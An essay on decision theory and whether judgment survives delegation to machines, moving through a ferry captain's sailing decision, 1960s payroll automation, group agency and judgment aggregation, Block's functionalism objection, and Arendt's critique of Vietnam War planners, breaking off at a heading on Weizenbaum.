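# Whether judgment survives when decisions are delegated from people to machines

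## The decision loop and the four jobs of judgment

Decision theory is the study of how a person, an organisation or a machine gets from what it knows and wants to what it does. Many accounts describe this process as a decision loop, in which the decision maker takes in data, infers what is missing, weighs what matters, acts, and uses the result as new data. People have always handed parts of this loop to deputies, clerks and committees, and since the mid-twentieth century to computers too. Scholars disagree about whether judgment survives when a computer takes over. Some hold that the loop runs equally well in a brain, an office or a machine, while others hold that automation loses or alters something. They disagree partly because they use the word "judgment" for different things.

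### A captain decides whether to sail

The captain of a car ferry must decide at six in the morning whether to make the seven o'clock crossing in a rising wind. She starts with data: the harbour's wind gauge, the swell at the buoy outside the breakwater, the tide table, and the number of lorries on the car deck. She can't measure what the sea will be like in mid-strait at half past seven, so she infers it from these data. This inference is prediction in the broad statistical sense used in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), where the word means filling in missing information from available data. Prediction in this sense includes forecasting, classification and diagnosis, such as working out whether a noise in the port engine means a worn bearing.

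Next she weighs what matters. A cancelled crossing strands two hundred people and a day's freight, a rough one may injure somebody, and a very bad one may lose the ship. This is judgment in at least one sense of the word. Then she acts, and keeps the ferry in port. By nine the wind has risen or dropped, which helps her decide about the ten o'clock sailing and how far to trust the forecast next time. But the feedback is partial, because she learns what the wind did and not how the ship would have handled it.

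Goldfarb and Lindsay note that in real organisations the phases run in parallel, with complicated feedback between them. They defend the cycle only as a useful way to distinguish functions. Military writers use a similar model, John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

The American social scientist Herbert Simon wrote in 1959 that anyone making a decision in real life has goals or values, knows certain facts about the surroundings, and draws inferences from both. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) build their model on that sentence in *Prediction and Judgment*, in a passage that the website OODA Loop reprints. They call Simon's values "judgment", his facts "data" and his inferences "prediction", and they add action and feedback to complete the loop. The captain's worry about injured passengers is a value, the buoy reading is a fact, and the three-metre swell she expects in mid-strait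 is an inference.

The translation is a little loose, because Simon's inferences start from both values and facts. The captain can infer from facts alone that the swell will reach three metres, but she can infer that she ought to stay in port only if she also cares about what a three-metre swell does to people. "Prediction" covers only the first inference. In an easy case, the second is arithmetic. If she rates an accident as two hundred times as bad as a cancellation, then, going by expected harm, she should sail only while the chance of an accident is below one in two hundred. In a hard case, she has to ask whether those are the right quantities to compare, and the three-part scheme has no obvious place for that question.

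Simon thought that reasoning could not supply its own starting points. In a 1983 passage quoted in Spender's *Simon and Knight* (2024), he says that reasoning can begin only once it has a set of values ("should's") and a set of facts ("is's"). Trying to justify these by logic only leads to further assumed values and facts, so both have to come from outside the inference. Simon's scheme does not specify who or what provides them, and Goldfarb and Lindsay describe their version as "agnostic about implementation", meaning that people, organisations or technology could carry out any part of it.

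### Four jobs under one name

Judgment, as people ordinarily talk about it, does at least four jobs in the captain's morning.

She does the first job, valuing, when she decides how good or bad each possible outcome would be. The figure of two hundred is an example. A better forecast would improve her estimate of the chance of an accident, but it wouldn't change that figure. Some economists use the word "judgment" only for this job. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) defines judgment as the process of determining payoffs.

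Framing is deciding what kind of situation this is, what is relevant to it, and when to revise that understanding. The captain has been treating the morning's decision as a question about weather. Then the purser mentions a passenger who is due for dialysis on the mainland at ten. The question is now partly medical, and there are options she had not considered (a helicopter, a lifeboat crew). Or she remembers that the harbour authority moved the buoy last week, so the swell reading now comes from a different patch of water. In both cases her understanding of the situation was wrong, even though her instruments work and her values have not changed.

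Applying is deciding whether a general rule or pattern fits the particular case, and noticing exceptions. Say the company forbids sailing in winds above forty knots. This morning the gauge shows thirty-eight, but the wind is blowing against the tide, which makes the waves short and steep, so the captain refuses to cross even though the rule permits it. On another day she might ask the office for permission to sail in forty-two knots, because the wind is coming off the land and the water is flat.

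The last job is answering for the decision, which means giving reasons for it, being open to challenge, and bearing the consequences. If the ferry sails and a passenger breaks a hip, the captain explains her log to an inquiry and may lose her licence. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary code for autonomous ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the master, or captain, keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. The code is for large cargo ships in international trade, so it would not cover this ferry (IMO, 2026).

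Answering for a decision can itself be split into different kinds of responsibility. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, a legal commentary from UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, separates the master's operational responsibility from the accountability of those who design, deploy or operate the software, and both of these from legal liability, which the MASS Code leaves unresolved. The commentary also raises the question of when a human can remain "genuinely responsible" once crew, remote operators, software and companies divide control. A name on a form shows who is supposed to answer for a decision, but it is weaker evidence that this person could have decided otherwise.

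Writers use "judgment" for more than one of these jobs without noticing, sometimes within one text. In their 2020 essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay define judgment as the specification of payoffs, which is valuing. Later they write that data may stop being relevant when the environment or the mission changes, and that human judgment is needed to understand when and why, which is framing. They also observe that some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, so a developer could write the consequences into the software beforehand, whereas diabetes, depression and hypertension call for a decision patient by patient. That decision looks like applying. They could reply that patients differ in what they value, so the diabetes case is valuing after all, and this is plausible for some treatment choices. The reply works less well for stale data, because knowing that the buoy has moved is not a view about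 how bad any outcome would be.

Two writers could therefore agree on every fact about the software that decides when the ferry sails and still disagree about whether it exercises judgment. One says it does, because it picks out the mornings when wind against tide makes the forty-knot rule unsafe. The other says it doesn't, because no inquiry can question it and it has no licence to lose. Both can be right, because the first uses "judgment" to mean applying and the second uses it to mean answering.

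"Judgment" also has a sense that falls outside all four jobs. The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita writes that expert political judgment is a poor source of reliable predictions, citing Philip Tetlock and Richard Posner. "Judgment" here means forecasting by expert opinion, which belongs to the prediction step. Evidence about experts' forecasts cannot show that they are bad at valuing, that is, at knowing what matters. A few lines later he uses the word in a different sense, next to "discernment and wisdom", for a quality that some experts have and that their training does not give them.

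### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing one or more functions of a decision loop to another person, an organisation or a machine. Definitions differ over what is transferred. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people hand work to AI systems, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability. On the narrower definition, the captain can delegate the sailing decision and still be accountable for it, while on the wider one some of that accountability is transferred too. It seems better to leave open whether accountability is transferred and find out case by case.

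The smallest step is to hand over a single function, as when the ferry company buys a program that forecasts wave heights and the captain does everything else. Engineers have long divided automation by function. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four classes of function (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which a designer can automate to a different extent. They warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A captain with a forecasting program spends less time reading the buoy and more time deciding when to trust the program's forecasts.

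A company can also hand over the whole loop while a person watches. The ferry takes its own readings, makes its own forecast, and leaves or stays, while an operator ashore follows it on a screen. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that, under the IMO's code, crew on board or ashore should be able to interpret the system's outputs, supervise it, verify the decisions it initiates, and intervene or override if necessary. An override is a human decision that departs from what the machine recommends. An operator can do little of this if they can't tell why the ship has slowed down, or if they have thirty ships on the screen. On the second difficulty, Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of "span of control" from management theory to ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and too many errors.

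The arrangement also depends on when the operator looks. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. Under event-triggered monitoring, the system alerts a person when something unusual happens, so whoever set the trigger has already decided what counts as unusual. The operator no longer does that part of the framing, even while on duty.

At the far end, nobody watches the ferry as it runs its timetable, though a manager may read the logs at the end of the month. Whether that is tolerable depends largely on whether anyone can undo a mistake. A manager can correct a bad timetable the following week, but cannot undo a wreck. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want stricter limits on authority for irreversible tasks. They add that people would need to trust fully autonomous agents with moral decisions, and they consider present agents "severely lacking"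 in that respect.

Operating a ship remotely is different from delegating its decisions to a machine. The IMO's code covers remotely operated ships as well as autonomous ones, even with crew on board, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which is based on an advanced draft. A captain who makes the sailing decision from an office ashore is still making it herself.

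The degree of delegation also does not determine which of the four jobs move. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a control loop with only three functions (sensing, decision-making and intervention) and treats goal-setting as a separate requirement for being in control. On this account, the ferry's owners could give the entire loop to a machine and remain in control, provided that they can still set and reset its goals and that the machine reliably achieves them. How the owners phrase those goals then matters a great deal. *Babysitting AI Agents* points out that AI agents (language models connected to tools so that they can plan and carry out steps towards a goal) work from vague instructions in ordinary language, which gives them more discretion. "Do not sail when waves exceed two and a half metres" leaves the machine little to decide, whereas "Run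 a sensible service today" also hands over valuing and framing, even with the same machine and the same operator at the screen.

### What became of each job

For any case of delegation, whether to a 1960s payroll office's computer or to an AI agent in 2026, we can therefore ask which functions of the loop people handed over and what happened to each of the four jobs that judgment did there. Each job may have stayed with the same person, moved to another person or to an earlier time, passed to the machine, or stopped being done at all.

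Suppose the ferry company installs a system that cancels any crossing for which it forecasts waves above two and a half metres. The machine now does the predicting, and the valuing has moved to the managers, who weighed cancelled crossings against injuries last winter and set one limit for the whole season. This is prespecified judgment, in which people write down values and exceptions in advance so that a machine can act on them without further input. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect it to concentrate decisions at the top of an organisation, since one judgment then covers many cases. They leave open, for any given system, "who makes the motivating judgments and when".

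The machine does only part of the job of applying the limit. It compares each forecast with the limit, but nobody checks whether the limit suits a morning when the wind blows against the tide. Nobody frames the situation either, unless the clerk who sold the dialysis patient a ticket has somebody to telephone. The captain still signs the log, but she has kept the job of answering for the decision only if she can refuse a crossing that the system allows or sail when it cancels.

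A job that nobody does is harder to spot than one that a machine does badly, because it produces no output to inspect. One way to look for it is to change a fact and ask whether anything in the arrangement would respond. This system cancels the same crossings whether or not the dialysis patient is on board. Long chains of delegation make such gaps more likely. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without critical thought. They warn that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, each may pass on a small misunderstanding that none of them examines. The ferry company could have the same problem without any AI agents, if the managers assumed that the software supplier had thought about tides and the supplier assumed that the captain would.

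## The payroll office and the computer program: whether one decision process can run in people, organisations and machines

Payroll, unlike the ferry, is a real case. In the 1950s and 1960s companies bought computers largely to do clerical work that they already understood, and preparing wages was a standard example. In *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, a conference paper written in 1966, the organisation researchers Klahr and Leavitt use payroll to argue that a group of people and a computer program can be interchangeable. They start with the payroll office of a large manufacturer before it had a computer.

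### Clerks, routines and an executive program

The company had to pay wages on a regular date, the deadline was tight, and one person could not do all the calculations. So it worked out the steps, assigned each one to a particular clerk, fixed their order, and appointed supervisors. Klahr and Leavitt say the task "becomes programmed", although the company had no computer yet.

They generalise from this that, in the long run and other things equal, people build similar organisations for similar tasks. Armies look more like other armies than like universities. A repetitive, well-defined task such as payroll leads to specialised roles and a hierarchy. Scheduling a factory's production, where the output is a plan, leads to a looser structure with some committees. Decisions about building new plant lead to a structure so loose that they call it "Jellolike". Their evidence is mostly everyday observation,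 plus laboratory experiments in which groups with routine deductive tasks became centralised and groups whose tasks needed inference did not.

Klahr and Leavitt then claim that tasks shape programs in the same way. Complex programs of the time consisted of closed routines (self-contained pieces of code) run by an executive program. A closed routine takes in some numbers, performs one operation and returns the result. It has access to very little of the information in the system, so a routine for tax deductions can run without any data on what the factory makes. The executive program has access to much more. It takes in information from outside, checks which jobs remain, stops one routine and starts another, monitors for errors, allocates computer time, passes results from one stage to the next, and cleans up afterwards. Klahr and Leavitt invite the reader to replace "program" with "organization"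 in their list, which then describes an office manager's work fairly well.

A computer program can replace the payroll office. Closed routines can do the clerks' arithmetic and filing, and a simple executive program can do much of the supervisors' coordinating. If computers had existed when the company first had a large payroll, it might have given the job to a program from the start, provided the program cost no more than the clerks.

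The fact that the same task shaped both the payroll office and the program does not guarantee that one can replace the other. Two things can have similar designs without being substitutes, and an abacus can stand in for a pocket calculator without resembling it inside. The paper gives a stronger reason elsewhere. For the executive program's purposes, a routine is only a relation between inputs and outputs, so any functionally equivalent routine will do. By the same reasoning, a clerk and a routine that turn the same timesheets into the same deductions are interchangeable to the rest of the office.

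This version also survives an objection that Emery, a participant, raised at the conference. He pointed out that a bigger computer can take on bigger subtasks, so payroll programs for large and small machines are different sorts of program. Klahr agreed. But the employees don't care how the program divides up the work, as long as their cheques are right.

Klahr and Leavitt also gave a working example from Westinghouse, where more than a hundred sales offices could send orders by teletype to a central computer. The computer found the goods at the warehouse nearest the customer, sent the warehouse its shipping instructions, worked out the sales tax, printed the invoice, and reordered stock by formula when it ran low. For a routine order, it started sending the shipping instructions an average of less than three seconds after receiving the complete order. The system had replaced several classes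 of clerks, inventory controllers and supervisors.

### The forecast about judgment and intuition

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had already predicted that computers would take on decisions much higher up the organisation. Simon gave their joint address at an operations research banquet in Pittsburgh in November 1957, and it was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of the address. They call a problem well-structured if people can state it explicitly in numbers and solve it with known, feasible computations. A problem may not meet this definition because its variables are words (drafting a sick-leave policy), its goal is vague (evaluating a school system), or no workable algorithm exists.

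Simon and Newell conceded that most of an executive's important decisions were closer to the ill-structured end, where companies still relied on experienced managers and their "judgment and intuition". But they thought this would soon change, because researchers had begun to write heuristic programs, which search for a solution by making good but fallible guesses. They wrote that "Intuition, insight, and learning are no longer exclusive possessions of humans". Their best example was a program that discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. They expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.

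The mathematician Richard Bellman immediately objected that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", according to Simon and Newell's reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958). The timetable was certainly wrong. In 1966 Klahr and Leavitt noticed, with some embarrassment, that their own predictions closely resembled those made eight years earlier, and no computer beat the reigning chess champion in a match until 1997. Open Philanthropy (2016) points out that the broadest prediction, that machines would handle the whole range of problems that human minds handle, had no date. A delay of decades is weak evidence against a claim about what is possible.

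A more serious difficulty is that "ill-structured" covers different kinds of problem. Chess has no workable algorithm, because nobody can examine every line of play, but its goal is clear. A heuristic program that plays chess well has dealt with the missing algorithm, but it has not shown how to deal with a vague goal, such as a school system's goal of balancing exam results against children's happiness. Deciding how much weight to give each is valuing, and deciding what a sick-leave policy is supposed to cover is partly framing. Success at chess is weak evidence that a program can do either.

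Simon also came to describe an experienced manager's intuition as the recognition of patterns stored from earlier cases. If he was right, much of what managers call judgment is prediction, and there is no obvious reason why a machine shouldn't do it. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg doubted Simon's view of intuition, and says his doubts began with a book review (Mintzberg, *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"*, 1977).

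Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) separates programmed from nonprogrammed decisions. A decision is programmed to the extent that it recurs and the organisation has a definite procedure for it, and nonprogrammed to the extent that it is new, ill-structured and consequential, so no procedure is ready. Simon treated these as the two ends of a scale. Management writers widely adopted the distinction, and a Pearson textbook note lists his book beside Peter Drucker's among the works that draw it. A programmed decision can be carried out by a person or a machine, so payroll was already a programmed decision when clerks did it by hand.

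Klahr and Leavitt tried to extend their parallel to nonprogrammed decisions. They write that at the top of a company it is often unclear whether a problem exists or when somebody has solved it. Executives handle such matters in loose groups where anyone can interrupt anyone else. A program for the same work would need heuristics, and an executive program in which no part fully controls the others. A participant named Rescher replied that similar structures may well arise from well-defined tasks, but that nothing follows about tasks with no definition. Leavitt answered that tasks with unclear boundaries form a real class, but admitted that this might be a tautology. Rescher seems to have had the stronger argument, because two companies can both face vague problems without facing similar ones.

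Klahr and Leavitt name places where the analogy weakens. Organisations make things as well as process information, so an insurance company fits the model of a computer program much better than a car manufacturer does. They set aside whether replacing people would be affordable or socially desirable. They consider the single-mindedness of heuristic programs a serious limitation, and quote a remark that "when a computer program is purposive it is too purposive". A good foreman attends to things outside his written job description, and some of them matter to the work. Klahr and Leavitt thought programs would need this flexibility of attention before they could be interchangeable with company presidents. In terms of the four jobs, they had identified framing and the part of applying that consists of noticing exceptions.

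### Firms and AI systems as agents

Goldfarb and Lindsay describe their decision model as "agnostic about implementation", which is a modern form of the old thesis that one decision process can run in people, organisations and machines. A single decision loop can also mix human, organisational and technological components, and OODA Loop's editors describe their website as an implementation that uses all three. But a model that doesn't specify who or what carries out the process cannot by itself establish that anything other than a person could, which requires a separate argument about what it takes to be a decision maker.

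The philosopher Christian List gives three conditions for an intentional agent in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. His example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. A firm could meet the same conditions if its sales reports and forecasts guide what it does, its board has adopted a target, and its departments act on both.

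List argues that talk of what a firm believes need not be shorthand for what its managers believe. Economists and political scientists can't make sense of how firms and states behave without treating them as agents, and he holds that if a good explanation can't do without some property, we have provisional grounds for thinking the property real. He compares this with the grounds for believing in gravity. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. The people who happen to be walking down a street do not count as an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing.

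List thinks that sufficiently autonomous AI systems meet the conditions too. On his view, agency can have biological, electronic or social hardware, and group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social. But he thinks some limited systems are better seen as advanced tools, and a payroll program is presumably one of these. It can carry out part of a decision loop without being a decision maker itself, though the firm that runs it may still be an agent.

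Language models are a harder case because they may give different answers to the same question when users phrase it differently, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that training a system to predict text could produce belief-like states as a by-product, because an accurate map of the world helps with prediction. He cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates. He also argues that correctly describing a system as an algorithm does not rule out describing it as an agent, just as correctly describing a person's neurons firing does not rule out that the person voted for a reason. This argument answers the objection that a model is "only" an algorithm better than it answers the problem of inconsistent answers. Whether a given system has stable beliefs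 is largely an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems.

List's conditions for intentional agency don't specify where an agent's goals must come from. An AI system whose developer wrote all its goals could still represent the world, pursue those goals and count as an intentional agent. Showing that a machine is an agent in this sense therefore doesn't show that it values anything. List treats moral agency as more demanding and discusses responsibility separately.

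### Three judges and one court

If an organisation can have beliefs of its own, the obvious way to form them is by a vote among its members. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows how this can go wrong, using an example from legal scholarship in which three judges decide a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it. "Judgment" here means a yes or no to a proposition, which a court reaches mostly by applying the law.

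| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. Judge 1 finds no breach and so no liability, Judge 2 finds no contract and so no liability, and Judge 3 finds both and holds the defendant liable. But the answers in the majority row contradict the law that all three accept, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. It arises because a different pair of judges forms the majority in each column, and only Judge 3 is in both of the pairs that said yes.

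The court can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the conclusion, or by voting on the two premises and drawing the conclusion from them. With the same three opinions, the defendant is not liable under the first procedure and liable under the second. In another example from List and Pettit, workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the device is effective, and a majority thinks the loss of pay is bearable. But each worker rejects one of these three premises and so opposes the plan. If the group votes on the premises, it still adopts the plan.

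The difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can avoid it while meeting a short set of conditions, which List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, sets out as follows. There are at least two people. The agenda contains at least two separate propositions, p and q, together with a compound of them such as "p and q", and the negation of each proposition on it. The rule must then satisfy four requirements:

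- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of consistent and complete individual judgments.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments come out consistent and complete, so that for each proposition the group accepts either it or its negation.
- Systematicity: the group's view on each proposition depends only on the members' views on that same proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
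- Anonymity: all members count equally.

The theorem is that no rule satisfies all four. The three judges are enough to show why for a group of three. Two judges believe that there was a contract, two believe that the defendant broke it, and two believe that the defendant is not liable. Anonymity makes it irrelevant which two they are, and systematicity makes it irrelevant which proposition they support. So the rule has to accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court holds that there was a contract and a breach but no liability. If it rejects them, completeness forces the court to accept the opposites, and it holds that there was no contract and no breach and yet the defendant is liable. Both outcomes are inconsistent. (With an even number of judges a tied vote is enough, because a statement and its negation then have equal support.)

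To avoid the paradox, a group has to give something up. It can assume that only some combinations of opinion will arise. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that the paradox disappears under what he calls unidimensional alignment, which holds when the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The three judges can't form such a line. A group can also give up complete judgments, for example by requiring unanimity and leaving some questions open, or give up systematicity by voting only on the premises. Giving up anonymity alone is less attractive. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) recounts how Dietrich and List showed that, across a broad class of logics, any rule that settles each proposition independently makes one member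 a dictator.

The result gives a precise sense to the idea that a group's judgment is distinct from its members' judgments. The group's view on a question need not be a function of its members' views on that question, even though the members and the procedure alone determine it. Somebody therefore has to choose the procedure, and this choice can decide the case. The result doesn't imply that the group has a mind, since a pocket calculator could apply the premise-based rule. The dilemma also makes it harder to answer for a decision. The worker-owned company can give good reasons for giving up the pay rise, since a majority accepted each of them, but no individual worker can sincerely defend the decision as right.

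### What Block's objection reaches

This argument draws on functionalism, the view that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays: what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. The material that plays the role does not matter. Hilary Putnam, who developed the view in the 1960s, pointed out that an octopus can presumably feel pain although its nervous system is very unlike ours. If beliefs and goals are roles in this sense, it would be odd if only nerve cells could fill them. The payroll clerk and the closed routine are a simple case of the same reasoning.

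In "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), the philosopher Ned Block imagines the people of China agreeing to imitate a single human mind for an hour. Each of a billion people gets a two-way radio and one simple instruction, such as to send a certain signal whenever certain other signals arrive. Together they control an artificial body, and the pattern of signals among them matches the functional organisation of a person's mind. If functionalism is true, this system has whatever mental states the person has, including pain. Block doubted that the system would have any mental states, and especially that it would feel anything.

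Putnam, thinking of swarms of bees, had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that are themselves organised in the way pain requires. Block replied with another story, in which the particles of ordinary matter turn out to be tiny inhabited spaceships and we gradually absorb them by eating. It would be strange if this stopped us feeling pain, so the stipulation looks arbitrary. A functionalist who wants to deny that firms and nations have feelings needs a better reason.

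By Block's description, the nation responds to every input as the person would. If the person would keep a ferry in port, so would the artificial body, and for an hour at least the nation would take in data, infer, weigh and act. One can share Block's intuition that there is nothing it is like to be the nation and still agree that it went through these steps in deciding. His objection is strongest against the claim that function is enough for experience, and much weaker against List's conditions, which do not mention experience. List regards consciousness in AI as hypothetical and thinks it would affect how people ought to treat such a system.

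The separation may not be complete, because valuing could depend on experience, though experience may matter much more to where values first come from than to whether a system can use them. A ferry captain who rates a broken hip as far worse than a late arrival draws on knowing what pain is like, and one could argue that a system that feels nothing can store her rating but could never have arrived at it. That argument has some merit, but people constantly act on values they take from others without having had the experience themselves, and a captain who has never broken a bone can still set a sensible limit. Answering for a decision raises a similar doubt, since part of it is bearing the consequences. It is not obvious what a system without feelings would bear, although companies usually respond when courts fine them.

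### The same loop, the same results, the same jobs

The claim that one decision process can run in people, organisations and machines could mean that the same abstract loop can exist in each, that it performs equally well in each, or that all four jobs of judgment get done in each. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

The payroll program, the Westinghouse system and List's argument strongly support the claim that the same loop can exist in people, organisations and machines. The claim doesn't require much, since even a thermostat has a state that tracks the temperature, a setting, and a switch that brings the temperature towards that setting.

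The claim of equal performance does not hold in general. Klahr and Leavitt, who accept the common loop, propose testing how long a computation could be suspended without changing what goes into the system or what comes out. A three-hour pause makes no difference to a payroll, but a one-second pause in the control of a missile launch is intolerable because the missile has moved. A room of clerks and a computer could therefore follow identical steps and be interchangeable for the payroll but not for the missile launch. Block's nation would also be too slow for urgent tasks.

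Computing power also affects the answer. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, explains that practical decision tools can use only the calculations that available machines can carry out. Their designers therefore have to find either the best answer in a simplified version of the world or a good enough answer in a more realistic one. A large computer and a clerk with a desk calculator will need different simplifications, and may reach different decisions from the same facts and values.

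Goldfarb and Lindsay likewise don't expect people and machines to perform alike. They sort tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether people can define the judgment in advance. Machines have the advantage when both conditions hold, as in logistics and administration, and people have it when neither does, as in military strategy. Automation is risky when the goal is well defined but the data are poor. When data are plentiful but the judgment is difficult, they recommend that people and machines work together. Payroll belongs in the category most favourable to machines, so success in automating it is a poor guide to the other three.

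Whether all four jobs survive is a separate question. In payroll, neither the clerks nor the program did much valuing, because managers and unions had settled the rates of pay. Most of the framing had also been done already. Klahr and Leavitt describe how tasks often enter a company at the top in a vague form, and how executives define them and pass them down, level by level, until they are routine. Other people had therefore done most of the valuing and framing before a computer could take over the payroll, which helps to explain why the substitution went so smoothly.

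The office and the program differ in how they apply their instructions. Suppose a timesheet shows sixty hours for a lathe operator who, as the clerk happens to know, spent the week in hospital. She stops and telephones the foreman, although nothing in her instructions tells her to. The program pays him unless a programmer anticipated such a case and wrote a test for it. On paper the clerk was a closed routine, but she could also use her eyes, acquaintances and common sense, which nobody had designed into the office. List notes that group agents are made up of people, whereas people typically only design AI systems and set them running. An office can therefore draw on its members' judgment without having planned to, which a program cannot do.

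Participants at the 1966 conference disagreed about who answered for decisions even before computers reached the boardroom. Leavitt thought that decisions at the top tend to emerge from groups. Caesar insisted that final responsibility is clear, because one man has to make the decision. Delehanty saw an advantage in programs that search impersonally and present a "menu" of options, because no individual's name is then attached to a solution that fails. DeCarlo, who spoke from experience of IBM, added that top managers would love to have such a menu to blame. In the payroll office, an operator with a wrong pay packet could once take it to the clerk who had done the sum. After the change, his supervisor could still apologise and correct the amount, but she might have to ask a programmer why it was wrong.

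## War planning in Vietnam: the charge that calculation replaced judgment

A program took over the payroll clerks' work, but the best-known complaint that calculation has driven out judgment is about people who kept their jobs, the American planners of the Vietnam War. As defence secretary, Robert McNamara had commissioned a secret government history of American decisions on Vietnam. Thirty-six people compiled its forty-seven volumes, and in 1971 one of them leaked it to the press. It soon became known as the Pentagon Papers. That November The New York Review of Books published "Lying in Politics", in which the political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that the war's planners "did not judge, they calculated".

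She meant the group she called the problem-solvers. They had come into government from universities and think tanks, some of them trained in game theory and systems analysis (comparing policies by their measured costs and results). She didn't think them stupid, and she credited those who worked on the history with integrity. But she thought their habit of translating everything into numbers had let them put aside, day after day, facts they knew. If she was right, judgment can disappear from a decision even when people still carry out every step.

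### What the planners counted

In 1965 John McNaughton, a senior official under McNamara, assigned percentages to the aims of the war: 70 per cent to avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 to keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands, and 10 to a better, freer life for the South Vietnamese. Planners also put the odds at 70 to 30 that the Saigon government would reform, as against the Americans ending up like the French, who were defeated in 1954. By Arendt's account, they also used traffic accidents as a yardstick for how many American deaths the public would stand.

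Arendt argued that even odds of eighty to twenty against a general war would not alone justify taking the risk, because the loss would be so enormous. Any decision theorist would accept part of this objection. As with the ferry captain's sum, the odds are useless until somebody has compared the outcomes, so a planner who considers only the percentages has left out part of the calculation. If the chance of a general war is one in five, expected value favours going ahead only if the war would be less than four times as bad as success would be good.

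Arendt went further and called the risk incalculable, presumably meaning that nobody could honestly put a figure on how bad such a war would be. That is harder to establish, because someone who refuses a one-in-five chance of war on account of the stakes has in effect placed the war above that fourfold threshold, even if she never writes down a number.

Nobody could have used McNaughton's list to decide whether to send another division. It ranks the aims of the war, as a value judgment would, but leaves out the lives and money the war would take. Arendt suspected that he wrote it mainly to bring order to a debate about why the United States was fighting in Vietnam.

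According to Arendt, officials made nearly all their decisions knowing that they probably could not carry them out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not expect the bombing of North Vietnam to have a decisive effect, and when one objective failed, officials found another. In her view, the planners left out the consequences. They seemed unaware of what relocation, defoliation and napalm would do to the people they had come to save. They also did not ask what losing would mean in practice, though even a gambler should consider that before relying on percentages.

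Policymakers had evidence against their assumptions about the war. In 1961 intelligence officers estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the roughly 17,000 Viet Cong were local recruits. In 1964 the CIA told President Johnson that, with the possible exception of Cambodia, no country in the region was likely to fall quickly to communism if Laos and South Vietnam did. Policymakers still assumed that they faced a conspiracy directed from outside and that if one country fell, its neighbours would follow. The prediction step of the loop was working well, but they did not change their framing in response.

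The learning step failed too. The war correspondent and scholar Bernard Fall had suggested that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, might disown the war in the South if American bombers threatened his new factories. Walt Rostow, one of Johnson's chief advisers, took it as fact that Ho would give way because he had industry to protect. It soon became clear that North Vietnam had too little industry for the threat to work, but nobody corrected the assumption in time.

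This episode also counts against Arendt's slogan, because McNamara's systems analysts had advised against the bombing, while Rostow was reasoning from a theory about guerrillas. Arendt says that the older cold warriors, who saw a second Munich in every conciliatory gesture, damaged their judgment just as much without any mathematics. She put more weight on the war's real aim than on the problem-solvers' methods, which she did not think were the root of the disaster. That aim was to project an image of American power, and it required no knowledge of Vietnam. Her evidence supports the more modest claim that some officials avoided judging by relying on numbers and others by relying on historical parallels. Some officials kept judging, including George Ball, an under-secretary of state, who recommended immediate withdrawal in 1965.

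### Weizenbaum's two claims

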